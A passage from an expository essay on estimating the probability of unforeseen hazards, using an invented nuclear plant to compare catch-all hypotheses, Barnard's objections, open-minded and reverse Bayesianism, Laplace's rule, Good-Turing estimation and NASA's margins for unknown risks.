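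None of this rules out the plant's fourth row. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person can know she is unaware of something, as long as she does not know what it is. "We have probably missed a hazard" is knowledge of that kind, and the row expresses nothing more specific.

The result suggests that, unlike the person in Savage's egg example, the analysts did not make the fourth row by merging more detailed states. The person with the eggs could have listed the detailed states but chose not to. An outsider who knows about jellyfish can describe the fourth row as a merger, but the analysts cannot. This matters for the rest of the model, because the analysts cannot calculate the row's likelihood and loss from its parts, as they could if they had merged states they knew.

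### The likelihood of the evidence under "something else"

If the catch-all $C$ were a merger of known hazards $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, the likelihood of some evidence $E$ would be a weighted average:

$$P(E \mid C) = \sum_k P(E \mid h_k)\,P(h_k \mid C)$$

To calculate the likelihood of a catch-all hypothesis, analysts would have to know how probable the evidence would be under each unlisted hazard, and how probable each of those hazards is if one of them is present. They know neither for hazards that nobody has imagined.

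The gap affects the listed hazards too. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a listed hazard $H_i$, meaning its probability after the evidence, as

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j) + P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

The unknown likelihood is in the denominator, and every listed hazard has the same denominator.

Suppose that a serious accident has begun at the plant and the operators do not yet know its cause. The table's figures then imply probabilities of 0.4 for a pipe break, 0.3 for a fire, 0.1 for a flood and 0.2 for something unlisted. The control room loses the signal from a sensor in the pump room, which the operators estimate would happen in 10% of pipe breaks, 60% of fires and 20% of floods. The listed hazards contribute 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.24 to the denominator of Bayes' theorem. The unlisted hazards contribute 0.2 times the probability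 that the signal would be lost in an accident of that kind, and the operators have to guess that probability.

| Assumed likelihood of the lost signal under the catch-all | Posterior probability of fire | Posterior probability of an unlisted accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The operators can still put an upper limit on the probability of an unlisted accident. No likelihood can exceed 1, so if they accept the starting figure of 0.2, that probability is now at most 0.45. Fire also remains 4.5 times as probable as a pipe break, whatever likelihood they guess for an unlisted accident. But they cannot say whether fire is more likely than not. The earlier example of an odd vibration has the same problem, because its ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of an unlisted accident was an assumption that no engineer could have measured.

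### Barnard against Savage and Lindley

Statisticians argued over this problem in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). Savage had said that probabilities, unlike likelihoods, add up to one. George Barnard replied that they do so only if every possible hypothesis is on the list. He thought nobody could ever make such a list, because someone with more imagination or knowledge might always propose another explanation.

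Savage answered that statisticians can complete any list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a particular datum given "something else" is likely to be especially vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality", but he thought "something else" usually had a very small probability. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know.

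Savage also had a way to avoid the question, which he illustrated with the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A chemist who tries to measure it assumes that there is one, although the metal might turn straight into gas or behave like glass. She can still use Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each melting point *given that there is one*, without knowing how probable her thermometer reading would be if there were none. Dennis Lindley made the same argument and called Barnard's objection a red herring. He said that a posterior distribution only gives the probabilities of the suggested hypotheses, conditional on there being nothing new, and that if somebody has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, statisticians will add it to the analysis.

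Maurice Bartlett objected that Lindley would then be inconsistent, because his probability for the new idea would be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero. He gave other hypotheses a probability of ε and was describing only how the remaining 1 − ε was distributed. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and added, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." (Mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny.)

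Lindley's arithmetic is correct. In the plant's case, his method gives the first line of the table, a probability of 0.75 for fire given that the cause is on the list. Barnard complained that such figures are hard to compare or act on. He imagined experiments on two pennies, each giving a probability of one third that the penny is unbiased, but each with a different list of alternatives. He saw no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley said that a third still means a third and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that Lindley should do so only if he knew the condition was true. I. J. Good, another participant, proposed a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that such a bet was possible but said it was not the aim.

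Barnard is right about the aim for a power plant. A gambler can call off his bet if an unlisted accident happens, but the accident still affects the people who live nearby. Egon Pearson suggested, perhaps as a joke, that statisticians know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they come to the answer. Readers make the same mistake when they take 0.008 to be the plant's whole risk.

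Conditional figures are also least informative when the evidence suggests that the cause is not on the list. Suppose that, instead of losing the signal, the operators see a reading that is a thousand times less probable under each listed hazard than the lost signal was. Given that the cause is on the list, the probability of fire is still 0.75, so operators who looked only at that figure would prepare to fight a fire. But if an unlisted accident had even a one-in-ten chance of producing the reading, the probability that the accident is unlisted is now about 99%.

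Barnard preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods alone, which avoids assigning any probability to the catch-all. He conceded that this gives the odds of one named hypothesis against another but not against "the rest of the universe". The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who reprinted the exchange in the blog post *G.A. Barnard*, adds that such comparisons can favour one hypothesis over another without evidence for either. In the plant example, the likelihoods favour fire over a pipe break by 6 to 1 for both the lost signal and the baffling reading.

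Savage held to the end of the exchange that people can have probabilities given "something else", although he expected them to be more intuitive than reasoned. The plant's analysts have some basis for an intuition. They should expect an unlisted hazard to produce readings that fit no listed one, so such a reading should raise the probability of the fourth row. How far it should rise depends on the likelihood of that reading given an unlisted hazard, which they would have to guess.

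### What an unimagined accident would cost

Many decisions depend on the expected loss, which is the sum of each hazard's probability times its damage. With a catch-all, the sum is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i + p_C\,x_C$$

where $x_C$ is the average damage from an unlisted accident. Suppose that the pipe accident at the plant would cost £500 million, a fire £200 million and a flood £1 billion. The listed hazards then have an expected loss of £2 million + £0.6 million + £1 million = £3.6 million a year. The flood is the worst of them, so the analysts might begin by assuming that an unlisted accident would be equally bad, and then try higher figures.

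| Assumed loss from an unlisted accident | Catch-all's expected yearly loss | Total expected yearly loss | Catch-all's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion (same as the flood) | £2 million | £5.6 million | 36% |
| £10 billion (10 times the flood) | £20 million | £23.6 million | 85% |
| £100 billion (100 times the flood) | £200 million | £203.6 million | 98% |

The catch-all's probability is 0.002 on every line, but the total expected loss varies by a factor of 36. On the last line, pipes, fires and floods contribute so little that halving the probability of every listed hazard would cut the expected loss by less than 1%.

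Even the right average could mislead. If 99 out of 100 unlisted accidents would each cost £100 million and the other £1 trillion, the average is about £10 billion, which is far from the cost of any of them. Almost all of that average comes from the worst case, and analysts who cannot describe any of the accidents cannot know whether such a case exists.

The harm from an accident at a nuclear plant depends largely on how much radioactive material escapes, and the plant contains a known amount. Analysts can therefore estimate the damage if all of it escaped in bad weather, without knowing what caused the release. This estimate is a rough upper limit on the loss. It may be far above the loss from the flood, and it depends on assumptions about how many people could evacuate in time.

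Some technologies offer no such limit. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed, and its possible side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson still think that people can put a rough value on outcomes they cannot describe. For instance, someone may go to a film festival partly hoping to discover a genre she has never heard of, and she can compare that prospect with an evening at home. But she probably knows from past festivals roughly how good or bad they can be, and nobody has such experience of cooling a planet.

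They also describe a policymaker whose decision table has a column for each event she foresees and a last column headed "??". She would prefer to go ahead with the project whichever foreseen event happened, but she decides against it because of the last column. If her preferences are coherent, observers can infer that she expects that, if something unforeseen happens, going ahead will turn out sufficiently worse than holding back.

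This shows that a person can refuse a project for fear of unknown hazards and still be maximising expected utility. However, the observers infer her estimate from her decision, whereas the plant's regulator needs an estimate before she can decide. A refusal alone would also not show whether the regulator thought an unlisted accident was likely or thought it would be catastrophic, because a probability of 0.002 and a loss of £100 billion give the same expected loss, £200 million a year, as a probability of 0.2 and a loss of £1 billion.

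## What happens to the probabilities when an unforeseen hazard is discovered?

Suppose a visiting engineer notices that jellyfish could block the invented plant's cooling intake. The analysts had never thought of this and now have to add a row for it to their table. They can't use Bayes' theorem to set its probability, because the theorem only revises the probabilities of propositions already in the model. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the analysts have to take the new row's probability from one or more of the others.

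### Taking the probability from the catch-all

In 1970, Shimony suggested that a new hypothesis should get its probability from the catch-all, which covers everything that nobody has seriously proposed yet. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021), he started from an idea he credited to Hilary Putnam, that scientists reason about a limited set of "seriously proposed" hypotheses and extend the set as people propose more. John Earman later called taking probability from the catch-all "shaving off".

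Suppose the analysts study the jellyfish and assign the hazard a yearly probability of 0.0015. They take this from the catch-all's 0.002, which leaves 0.0005 for whatever else they have missed. The other rows and the total of 0.010 stay the same, so the plant is still over the regulator's limit of 0.009. Without a catch-all, the total would have risen from 0.008 to about 0.0095 after the discovery, and the regulator would have licensed the plant and then had to reverse her decision. In this case the catch-all worked as its defenders hope, because the analysts had allowed for the jellyfish before they knew about them.

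A problem with this procedure is that every discovery makes the catch-all smaller. Earman worried that later theories would start with so little probability that they stood "not much of a fighting chance". At the plant, the next hazard's probability would have to come out of the remaining 0.0005, and the one after that out of even less. This would make sense if the plant had a known stock of hidden hazards and the analysts were working through it. But if a visitor spots in an afternoon what the analysts missed for years, they may reasonably conclude that their list is worse than they thought and might want a larger catch-all than before, which subtraction cannot produce.

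### Leaving the size of the catch-all open

Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a number. In 2016 the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn turned his idea into a formal system called open-minded Bayesianism. In their system, a hypothesis is a probability assignment over the possible data, or a set of such assignments. For example, "the coin is fair" gives every toss a probability of one half of landing heads. The catch-all is the set of all the assignments that do not belong to any listed hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not say how probable each member of this enormous set is, so the catch-all has no definite likelihood. Its own probability is a symbol, $\tau$, with no value attached. Each listed hypothesis $H_i$ then has the probability

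$$P(H_i) = (1-\tau)\,P(H_i \mid \text{the truth is on the list})$$

When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the catch-all splits into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The unknown factor $(1-\tau)$ is the same for every hypothesis on the list, so it cancels in the ratio of any two hypotheses' probabilities, and the split leaves that ratio unchanged. The same cancellation let the plant's operators compare the probabilities of a fire and a pipe break after they lost the sensor signal.

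Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a "vocal" version, which includes $\tau$ in every calculation, and a "silent" version, which omits it and reports only probabilities conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. They prefer a hybrid that stays silent until someone proposes a new hypothesis. The user then assigns the new hypothesis the probability it would have had at the start and recalculates everything from the evidence already collected.

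In the control room example, the operators gave an unlisted cause a probability of 0.2 before the signal failed. Suppose someone now thinks of jellyfish. The operators give them 0.15 of the 0.2, in line with the revised table, and estimate that a blockage would knock out the signal 80% of the time. Jellyfish then add 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 to the denominator of Bayes' theorem, alongside the earlier 0.04 for a pipe break, 0.18 for a fire and 0.02 for a flood. Given that the cause is on the longer list, the probability of fire is 0.18/0.36 = 0.5, and that of jellyfish is one third. The probability of fire has fallen from 0.75 without any new instrument reading, but fire is still 4.5 times as probable as a pipe break.

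Sterkenburg and de Heide find it unclear what the symbolic probability means. If $\tau$ is a definite number that the user doesn't know, then a new hypothesis can take 0.0015 from it only if $\tau$ is larger than 0.0015. If $\tau$ has no definite value, it is hard to see why it should limit anything. The regulator has a more practical objection, which is that an unspecified $\tau$ leaves the plant's total unspecified too.

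### Keeping the ratios without a catch-all

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that does not need a catch-all. They called it reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson state it for any two propositions $A$ and $B$ that the person already had in mind, that exclude each other and that both had positive probability. If $P$ gives her probabilities before she becomes aware of the new possibility and $P^+$ gives them afterwards, then

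$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Ordinary updating removes the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. The reverse procedure adds a possibility and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a tenant thinks that her new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. When it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat, she should still think so, because the sale seems to have nothing to do with the neighbours. Karni and Vierø support this rule with conditions on a person's preferences, chiefly that her preferences given the old possibilities should stay the same. Dietrich uses six axioms about choice to derive a parallel rule, in which the probabilities of all events unaffected by the change in awareness change by the same proportion.

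To apply the rule, the analysts start from a table with no catch-all, in which "no serious accident" has a probability of 0.992. They assign jellyfish a probability of 0.0015 and multiply every old probability by 0.9985.

| Entry | Taken from the catch-all | Reverse Bayesianism, no catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break followed by pump failure | 0.004 | 0.0039940 |
| Fire | 0.003 | 0.0029955 |
| Flood | 0.001 | 0.0009985 |
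| Jellyfish | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Catch-all | 0.0005 | none |
| Total for serious accidents | 0.010 | 0.009488 |
| No serious accident | 0.990 | 0.990512 |

The pipe-break figure changes slightly, even though nobody has learned anything about pipes, because the analysts treated jellyfish as a possibility outside everything in the old table. Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of discovery an expansion, as opposed to a refinement, which divides an old possibility into finer ones. If the last row had meant "none of the listed accidents", it would already have included the years with a jellyfish accident, and the discovery would only have divided that row. The pipe-break figure would then have stayed at 0.004, and the total would have been exactly 0.0095. So the result depends on what the analysts meant by the last row, which they had probably never thought about.

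Of the two columns, only the first still has anything set aside for the next surprise.

### Discoveries that change the old probabilities

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that thinking of a new possibility gives a person no reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it often does. They imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to the two simply being warm friends, and this seems rational. Similarly, when physicists became aware of Einstein's special theory of relativity and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in old claims about whether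 the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving.

Refining the known possibilities can have the same effect. Suppose a filmgoer knows that her cinema is showing a French or German film and wonders whether it is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. She expects simple language because she knows the owner is simple-minded, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

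The jellyfish could easily be a case of this kind. Suppose the engineers work out how jellyfish reach the intake and realise that the debris also wears down the emergency pump. They raise the pump's probability of failure from 0.04 to 0.06. A pipe break followed by pump failure then has a yearly probability of 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, which is twice the probability of a fire instead of four thirds of it. The total, including the 0.0005 left in the catch-all, rises to 0.012. The probability in the jellyfish row is still well within the old catch-all probability, but the old total was too low because the analysts had also underestimated a hazard on their list.

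One reply is that these examples involve two steps. The person first becomes aware of a possibility, which leaves the ratios alone, and then learns something from it, which changes them in the ordinary way. This may save the rule, but it makes the rule much less useful, because engineers revise their table after they have studied a new hazard, and by then the second step has usually happened. Another defence is that "the speed of light is always the same" expressed a different proposition before Einstein, so the rule never applied to it. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and it would be even stranger to say that "the pump fails" changed its meaning when someone raised the possibility of jellyfish.

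Reverse Bayesianism also faces a purely logical difficulty, like one the philosopher Anna Mahtani has raised. Among the plant's three original hazards, only floods start outside the plant. The analysts therefore gave "flood" and "an accident that starts outside the plant" the same probability, one third of the probability of fire. Jellyfish also come from outside, so giving them a positive probability makes an accident that starts outside more probable than a flood. At most one of the two propositions can then keep its old ratio to fire. Defenders of reverse Bayesianism would have to say which ratios the rule preserves, because the axioms of probability don't determine this.

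### A hazard too big for the catch-all

Suppose the analysts count the jellyfish more carefully and find that the hazard should have a probability of 0.005. They cannot take 0.005 from a catch-all of 0.002, but they have several ways to respond.

| Response | Jellyfish | Catch-all afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the old catch-all | just under 0.002 | almost nothing | 0.010 |
| Reverse Bayesianism, no catch-all | 0.005 | none | 0.01296 |
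| Use the full figure and empty the catch-all | 0.005 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Use the full figure and restore the catch-all | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

The first response keeps the probabilities consistent but reports less than half of the probability that the evidence supports, which no regulator should accept. Reverse Bayesianism can assign jellyfish the full 0.005 by reducing all the old rows in proportion, with nearly all of it coming from "no serious accident". But this works only if the old table has no row for unlisted hazards. The rule fails when the table includes the catch-all row, "an accident that is not a pipe break, a fire or a flood". That row is one of the old propositions, which together cover every possibility, so keeping all their ratios fixes its probability at 0.002. A jellyfish accident is only one way for the catch-all to be true, so it cannot have a higher probability.

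The analysts therefore have to admit that 0.010 was too low and raise it to at least 0.013. If they think they may have missed other hazards too, they also need to add a new catch-all. The last row of the table gives it the old value of 0.002, although after such a large mistake they have little reason to trust that figure.

How bad the mistake was depends on what they had claimed. If they presented the 0.002 as a reserve large enough for anything that might turn up, they were wrong. But they might have meant it as an average. Suppose they thought there was a 40% chance that the plant had one hidden hazard with a yearly probability of 0.005, and a 60% chance that it had none. The catch-all would then be 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002. If they found the hazard, they should raise the total to 0.013, and if a thorough search showed there was none, they should lower it to 0.008. The average of these, weighted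 40 to 60, is the original total of 0.010, so that total was a fair summary of what they knew.

On this reading, a catch-all can be exceeded without anyone having made a mistake, but some of the analysts' searches must lower the total. If a team's total rises with every discovery and never falls after a search that finds nothing, the team was setting its catch-all too low. Always subtracting is also wrong on this reading, because it keeps the total fixed, as if finding a hazard were no evidence about how dangerous the plant is.

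### Does the method lead to the truth in the end?

Bayesians often defend their choice of starting probabilities by pointing out that evidence will eventually correct them. This defence rests on a theorem that if the true hypothesis is on a fixed list and starts with a positive probability, then with probability 1 the user's forecasts will approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that when the list keeps growing, this can fail for every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, even after someone has added the true hypothesis.

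The silent version fails because it doesn't limit how much probability a new hypothesis can be given. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and this hypothesis is on the list. If people keep proposing new hypotheses that predict tails on the next toss with certainty, and the user gives each one 20%, her forecast for tails will repeatedly return to 20% or more, although the true probability is 10%.

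The hybrid version fails because a hypothesis that somebody invents after seeing the data can fit them perfectly. Making all new hypotheses share one limited catch-all looks safer but doesn't prevent this. Suppose a coin is fair and "fair" has a starting probability of 0.5. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those results and has a 90% chance of landing heads on each later toss. The user gives this hypothesis a starting probability of only 0.001. But that exact sequence has a probability of about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis and 1 under the new one. After recalculating, the user considers the new hypothesis about 2,000 times as probable as the true one, so she forecasts heads at close to 90%.

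One such episode would do no lasting harm, because later tosses would correct it. But Sterkenburg and de Heide show how these episodes can recur forever. Each new hypothesis gets half the starting probability of the one before, so the catch-all never runs out. Each is also introduced after a somewhat longer run of data that it fits, which makes up for its smaller starting probability. The true hypothesis keeps its starting probability throughout, but the forecasts still go wrong infinitely often. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is that false new hypotheses keep getting too much probability, whereas Earman had worried that new hypotheses would get too little.

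If people eventually stop proposing hypotheses, the usual guarantee holds again. Sterkenburg and de Heide also concede that real scientists would not keep mindlessly accepting new hypotheses once they had a good one. But scientists don't know when they have found the truth and can stop looking.

Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data that its inventor had already seen. The user treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as she did. Its probability when added therefore equals its starting probability, and only later data can raise it. In the coin example, the new hypothesis stays at about 0.001 until it successfully predicts new data. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, with this rule and a fixed catch-all, the user's forecasts of the next observation approach the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on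 the list. They suspect that the same holds for forecasts of the more distant future, but have not proved it.

The repaired rule can discard good evidence, as the control room example shows. Before anyone thought of jellyfish, the operators' listed hazards together gave the lost signal a probability of 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. The repaired rule assumes that jellyfish would also produce the lost signal with probability 0.3, instead of 0.8, which lowers the probability of jellyfish from one third to 16%. This is sensible if the operators arrived at 80% by looking for a story that fitted the lost signal, but not if they took it from records of jellyfish at other plants, which are independent of what happened in this control room. Any rule that ignores where a likelihood came from will either give too much weight to the first kind or too little to the second. Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted old evidence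 to be able to support a new theory even when that evidence had prompted it. In their main example, a food inspector suspects that her test strips are contaminated only after five dishes out of five test positive for Salmonella, and they want those results to count in favour of her suspicion.

In any case, the guarantee offers little reassurance for a power plant. It describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, and a plant that has one serious accident a century will not supply enough of them. It also requires a fixed catch-all. Analysts who refill theirs whenever a discovery exceeds it, as they would have to after finding a hazard with a probability of 0.005, are no longer following the rule that Sterkenburg and de Heide proved safe. They could avoid refilling only by making the catch-all large enough at the start, and none of these rules determines how large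 it must be.

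## Can the probability of unforeseen hazards be estimated?

The plant's analysts still need a reason to prefer 0.002 to 0.0002 or 0.02. Nobody can keep a record of accidents that no one has imagined, so statisticians and engineers have instead estimated the probability of unlisted hazards from records of years without a major accident, of minor incidents that surprised someone, or of past risk assessments that turned out too optimistic.

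### Counting quiet years

Suppose the plant has run for 40 years without a serious accident of an unlisted kind. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to turn such a record into a probability. He supposed that the event has some fixed but unknown yearly probability $q$, and that before any evidence $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a "uniform prior"). The probability of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-q)^n$, so a long quiet record favours small values of $q$. Averaging over all values with these weights gives his rule of succession:

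$$P(\text{accident next year}) = \frac{\int_0^1 q\,(1-q)^n\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 40 quiet years the estimated probability is 1/42, or about 0.024, which is twelve times the analysts' figure of 0.002. The estimate would take 498 quiet years to fall to 0.002.

Much of that 0.024 comes from the uniform prior. Before the plant opens, $n$ is zero, and the rule gives a probability of one half that an unforeseen accident will happen in the first year. If the analysts count days instead of years, it gives one half for the first day and 365/366 for the first year. Few engineers would accept either result. A team that knows similar plants might instead start with an average of 0.002, given about the weight of 500 years of experience. Forty years without an unforeseen accident would then lower the estimate to 1/540, or 0.00185. Analysts can use this method to work out how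 much such a record should change the catch-all probability, but one plant's record is too short to change it much.

Analysts can get a longer record by pooling plants. With $s$ unforeseen accidents in $n$ plant-years, Laplace's rule gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$. If 50 similar plants have each run for 40 years, and the risk models of the day missed three of their serious accidents, the estimate is 4/2,002, or about 0.002 per plant-year. The analysts have to classify each accident by whether the models included it when it happened. Otherwise they will add every surprise to the models afterwards and count zero unforeseen accidents, which was the problem with Kaplan and Garrick's record for their "other" category. Pooling also assumes that the plant being assessed is like the other 49.

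Human survival provides a much longer quiet record. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending the species each century, the chance of lasting that long would be $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is less than roughly one in 2,000 per century, provided that it has not been rising. This bound includes natural hazards that nobody has discovered, so it shows that evidence can limit the probability of a catch-all. One complication is that people could never have observed a record in which they died out. Analysts who pool data only from plants that are still running have a similar problem.

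### Counting kinds of incident

Serious accidents are rare, but minor incidents are common enough to count. Suppose the plant has had 40 in its 40 years, of 14 different kinds, and six of those kinds have occurred only once. I. J. Good published a way to use such counts in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague. The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, meaning the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared in the sample. If $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations, the estimate is

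$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{6}{40} = 0.15$$

This works because each incident can be left out in turn and compared with the other 39. For six of the 40, the others include none of the same type, so someone who had seen only the others would have been surprised 15% of the time. More generally, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of types seen exactly once in $n$ incidents is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ observations. The method does not require knowing how many types exist or describing the missing ones, but it does assume that incidents are independent draws and that the probabilities of the types stay the same.

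The 0.15 is the probability that an incident, if one occurs, will be of a new kind. It doesn't measure severity. At one incident a year, a new kind of incident would be expected about once in seven years, and most of these will be trivial. If one in 75 of these new kinds of incident became a serious accident, the yearly probability of such an accident would be 0.002. If the fraction were one in 750, it would be 0.0002, and we can't tell from the incident counts which fraction is right. A hazard that causes no minor incidents before a disaster would not have appeared in those counts.

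A type of incident can also be on the analysts' list but absent from the record, as flooding would be if the plant had never had a flood. To estimate the probability of hazards the list omits, the analysts would have to count only the incidents that no entry covered. They would also have to settle the categories in advance, because the estimate depends on how they classify incidents. If they file everything under "equipment fault", no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they describe each incident in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate is 1.

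Sandy Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, examined the Bayesian approach to the same problem. In 1838 Augustus De Morgan had adapted Laplace's rule to allow for unknown types. After $n$ observations of $t$ types, his formula gives the probability of a new type as $1/(n+t+1)$, which for the plant is 1/55, or 0.018. Oddly, the formula makes another new type less likely when the record contains more types.

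Zabell's own treatment avoids this. One can picture it as an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight $\theta$. Whenever someone draws the black ball, she returns it together with a ball of a colour not used before. Whenever she draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. Each coloured ball has weight 1, so after $n$ draws the probability of a new colour is

$$\frac{\theta}{n+\theta}$$

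Fourteen types in 40 incidents is about what one would expect if $\theta = 7$, and the formula then gives 7/47, or 0.15, in agreement with Good-Turing. Zabell derived rules of this form from some further conditions and a symmetry assumption, which is that the probability of a record depends only on how many types have appeared once, how many twice, and so on, and not on what the types are. This answers part of the complaint that nobody can assign a probability to something indescribable, because the assumption makes a description unnecessary. But a regulator cannot treat the types as interchangeable when one might be a blocked filter and another a meltdown.

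### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Instead of counting incidents, analysts could ask how often analyses like theirs contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a reported probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

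In one worked example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen if the argument is flawed. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, while the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The reader should therefore put the total probability at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Even if the experts refined their calculation and reported one in a trillion, the reader's answer would hardly change.

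The correction is modest for the plant because its estimated risk of 0.008 is already fairly large. If the analysts think there is a 10% chance that their assessment is unsound, and that the yearly risk would then average 0.028, the total is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.010, the same as with the catch-all. But a flawed assessment might also overstate the risk. If the risk given a flaw still averaged 0.008, there would be no correction. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for ordinary probabilities. Their correction raises the estimate only because they apply it to extremely small probabilities, where almost any alternative is higher.

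There are some data on $P(\neg A)$. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true error rate is higher. In hospitals, staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on the arithmetic. To use such figures, Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory ($T$), the adequacy of its model given the theory ($M$), and the correctness of its calculations ($C$):

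$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

A missing hazard is a fault in the model, so it accounts for only part of $P(\neg A)$. A misplaced decimal point in the fire calculation would also make the argument unsound, even if the list of hazards were complete.

Ord and colleagues recommend seeking a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This works well for arithmetic slips but poorly for unimagined hazards. Two teams that don't know that jellyfish can block an intake will both leave it out, and their agreement will look reassuring. The formula also needs $P(X \mid \neg A)$, which is harder to estimate. Retraction rates show how often scientists make serious mistakes, but not how dangerous a reactor is when its safety analysis contains one.

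### NASA's margins

Engineers have tried to measure this second quantity more directly by comparing what risk assessments could have predicted with how systems performed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), which NASA funded, makes this comparison with the Space Shuttle as its main example. The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger and Columbia.

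Teri Hamlin and colleagues applied the full Shuttle risk model, developed after the Columbia accident, to earlier flights. In hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on the first flight was about 1 in 12. Earlier forecasts had ranged from 1 in 35 to somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin then repeated the calculation as if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had happened, by giving debris strikes and solid rocket motor failures the low probabilities they had in the latest model. This estimates what a careful assessment would have found at the time. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times that estimate, and before the 87th it was about three times.

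For uncrewed rockets, Benjamin and colleagues could estimate total risk directly from failure rates. At the start of the Soviet Molniya/Soyuz programme, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, which used components already tested on an earlier rocket. In each programme, the total risk halved over roughly 40 flights as engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared.

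Benjamin and colleagues used these cases to draw up guidelines for the ratio of unforeseen to known risk. The last two columns below apply their ratios to the invented plant, whose known risk is 0.008.

| Ratio | Kind of system | Main basis | Plant's catch-all | Plant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation, with risk no longer falling | Shuttle and rockets after 125 flights | 0 | 0.008 |
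| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | Delta | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| About 2 | New technology, moderate time pressure | Atlas | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule | Shuttle | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, safety a much lower priority | Molniya/Soyuz | Up to 0.072 | Up to 0.080 |

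The analysts' estimate of 0.002 corresponds to a ratio of 0.25. That ratio might suit a plant that has run for 40 years, although the guidelines do not define a "cycle" for a machine that runs continuously. It would be too low for any new plant, and even a ratio of 1 would put the total well over the regulator's limit of 0.009. Delta's own record implies a ratio near 0, so the guidelines seem somewhat cautious at that point.

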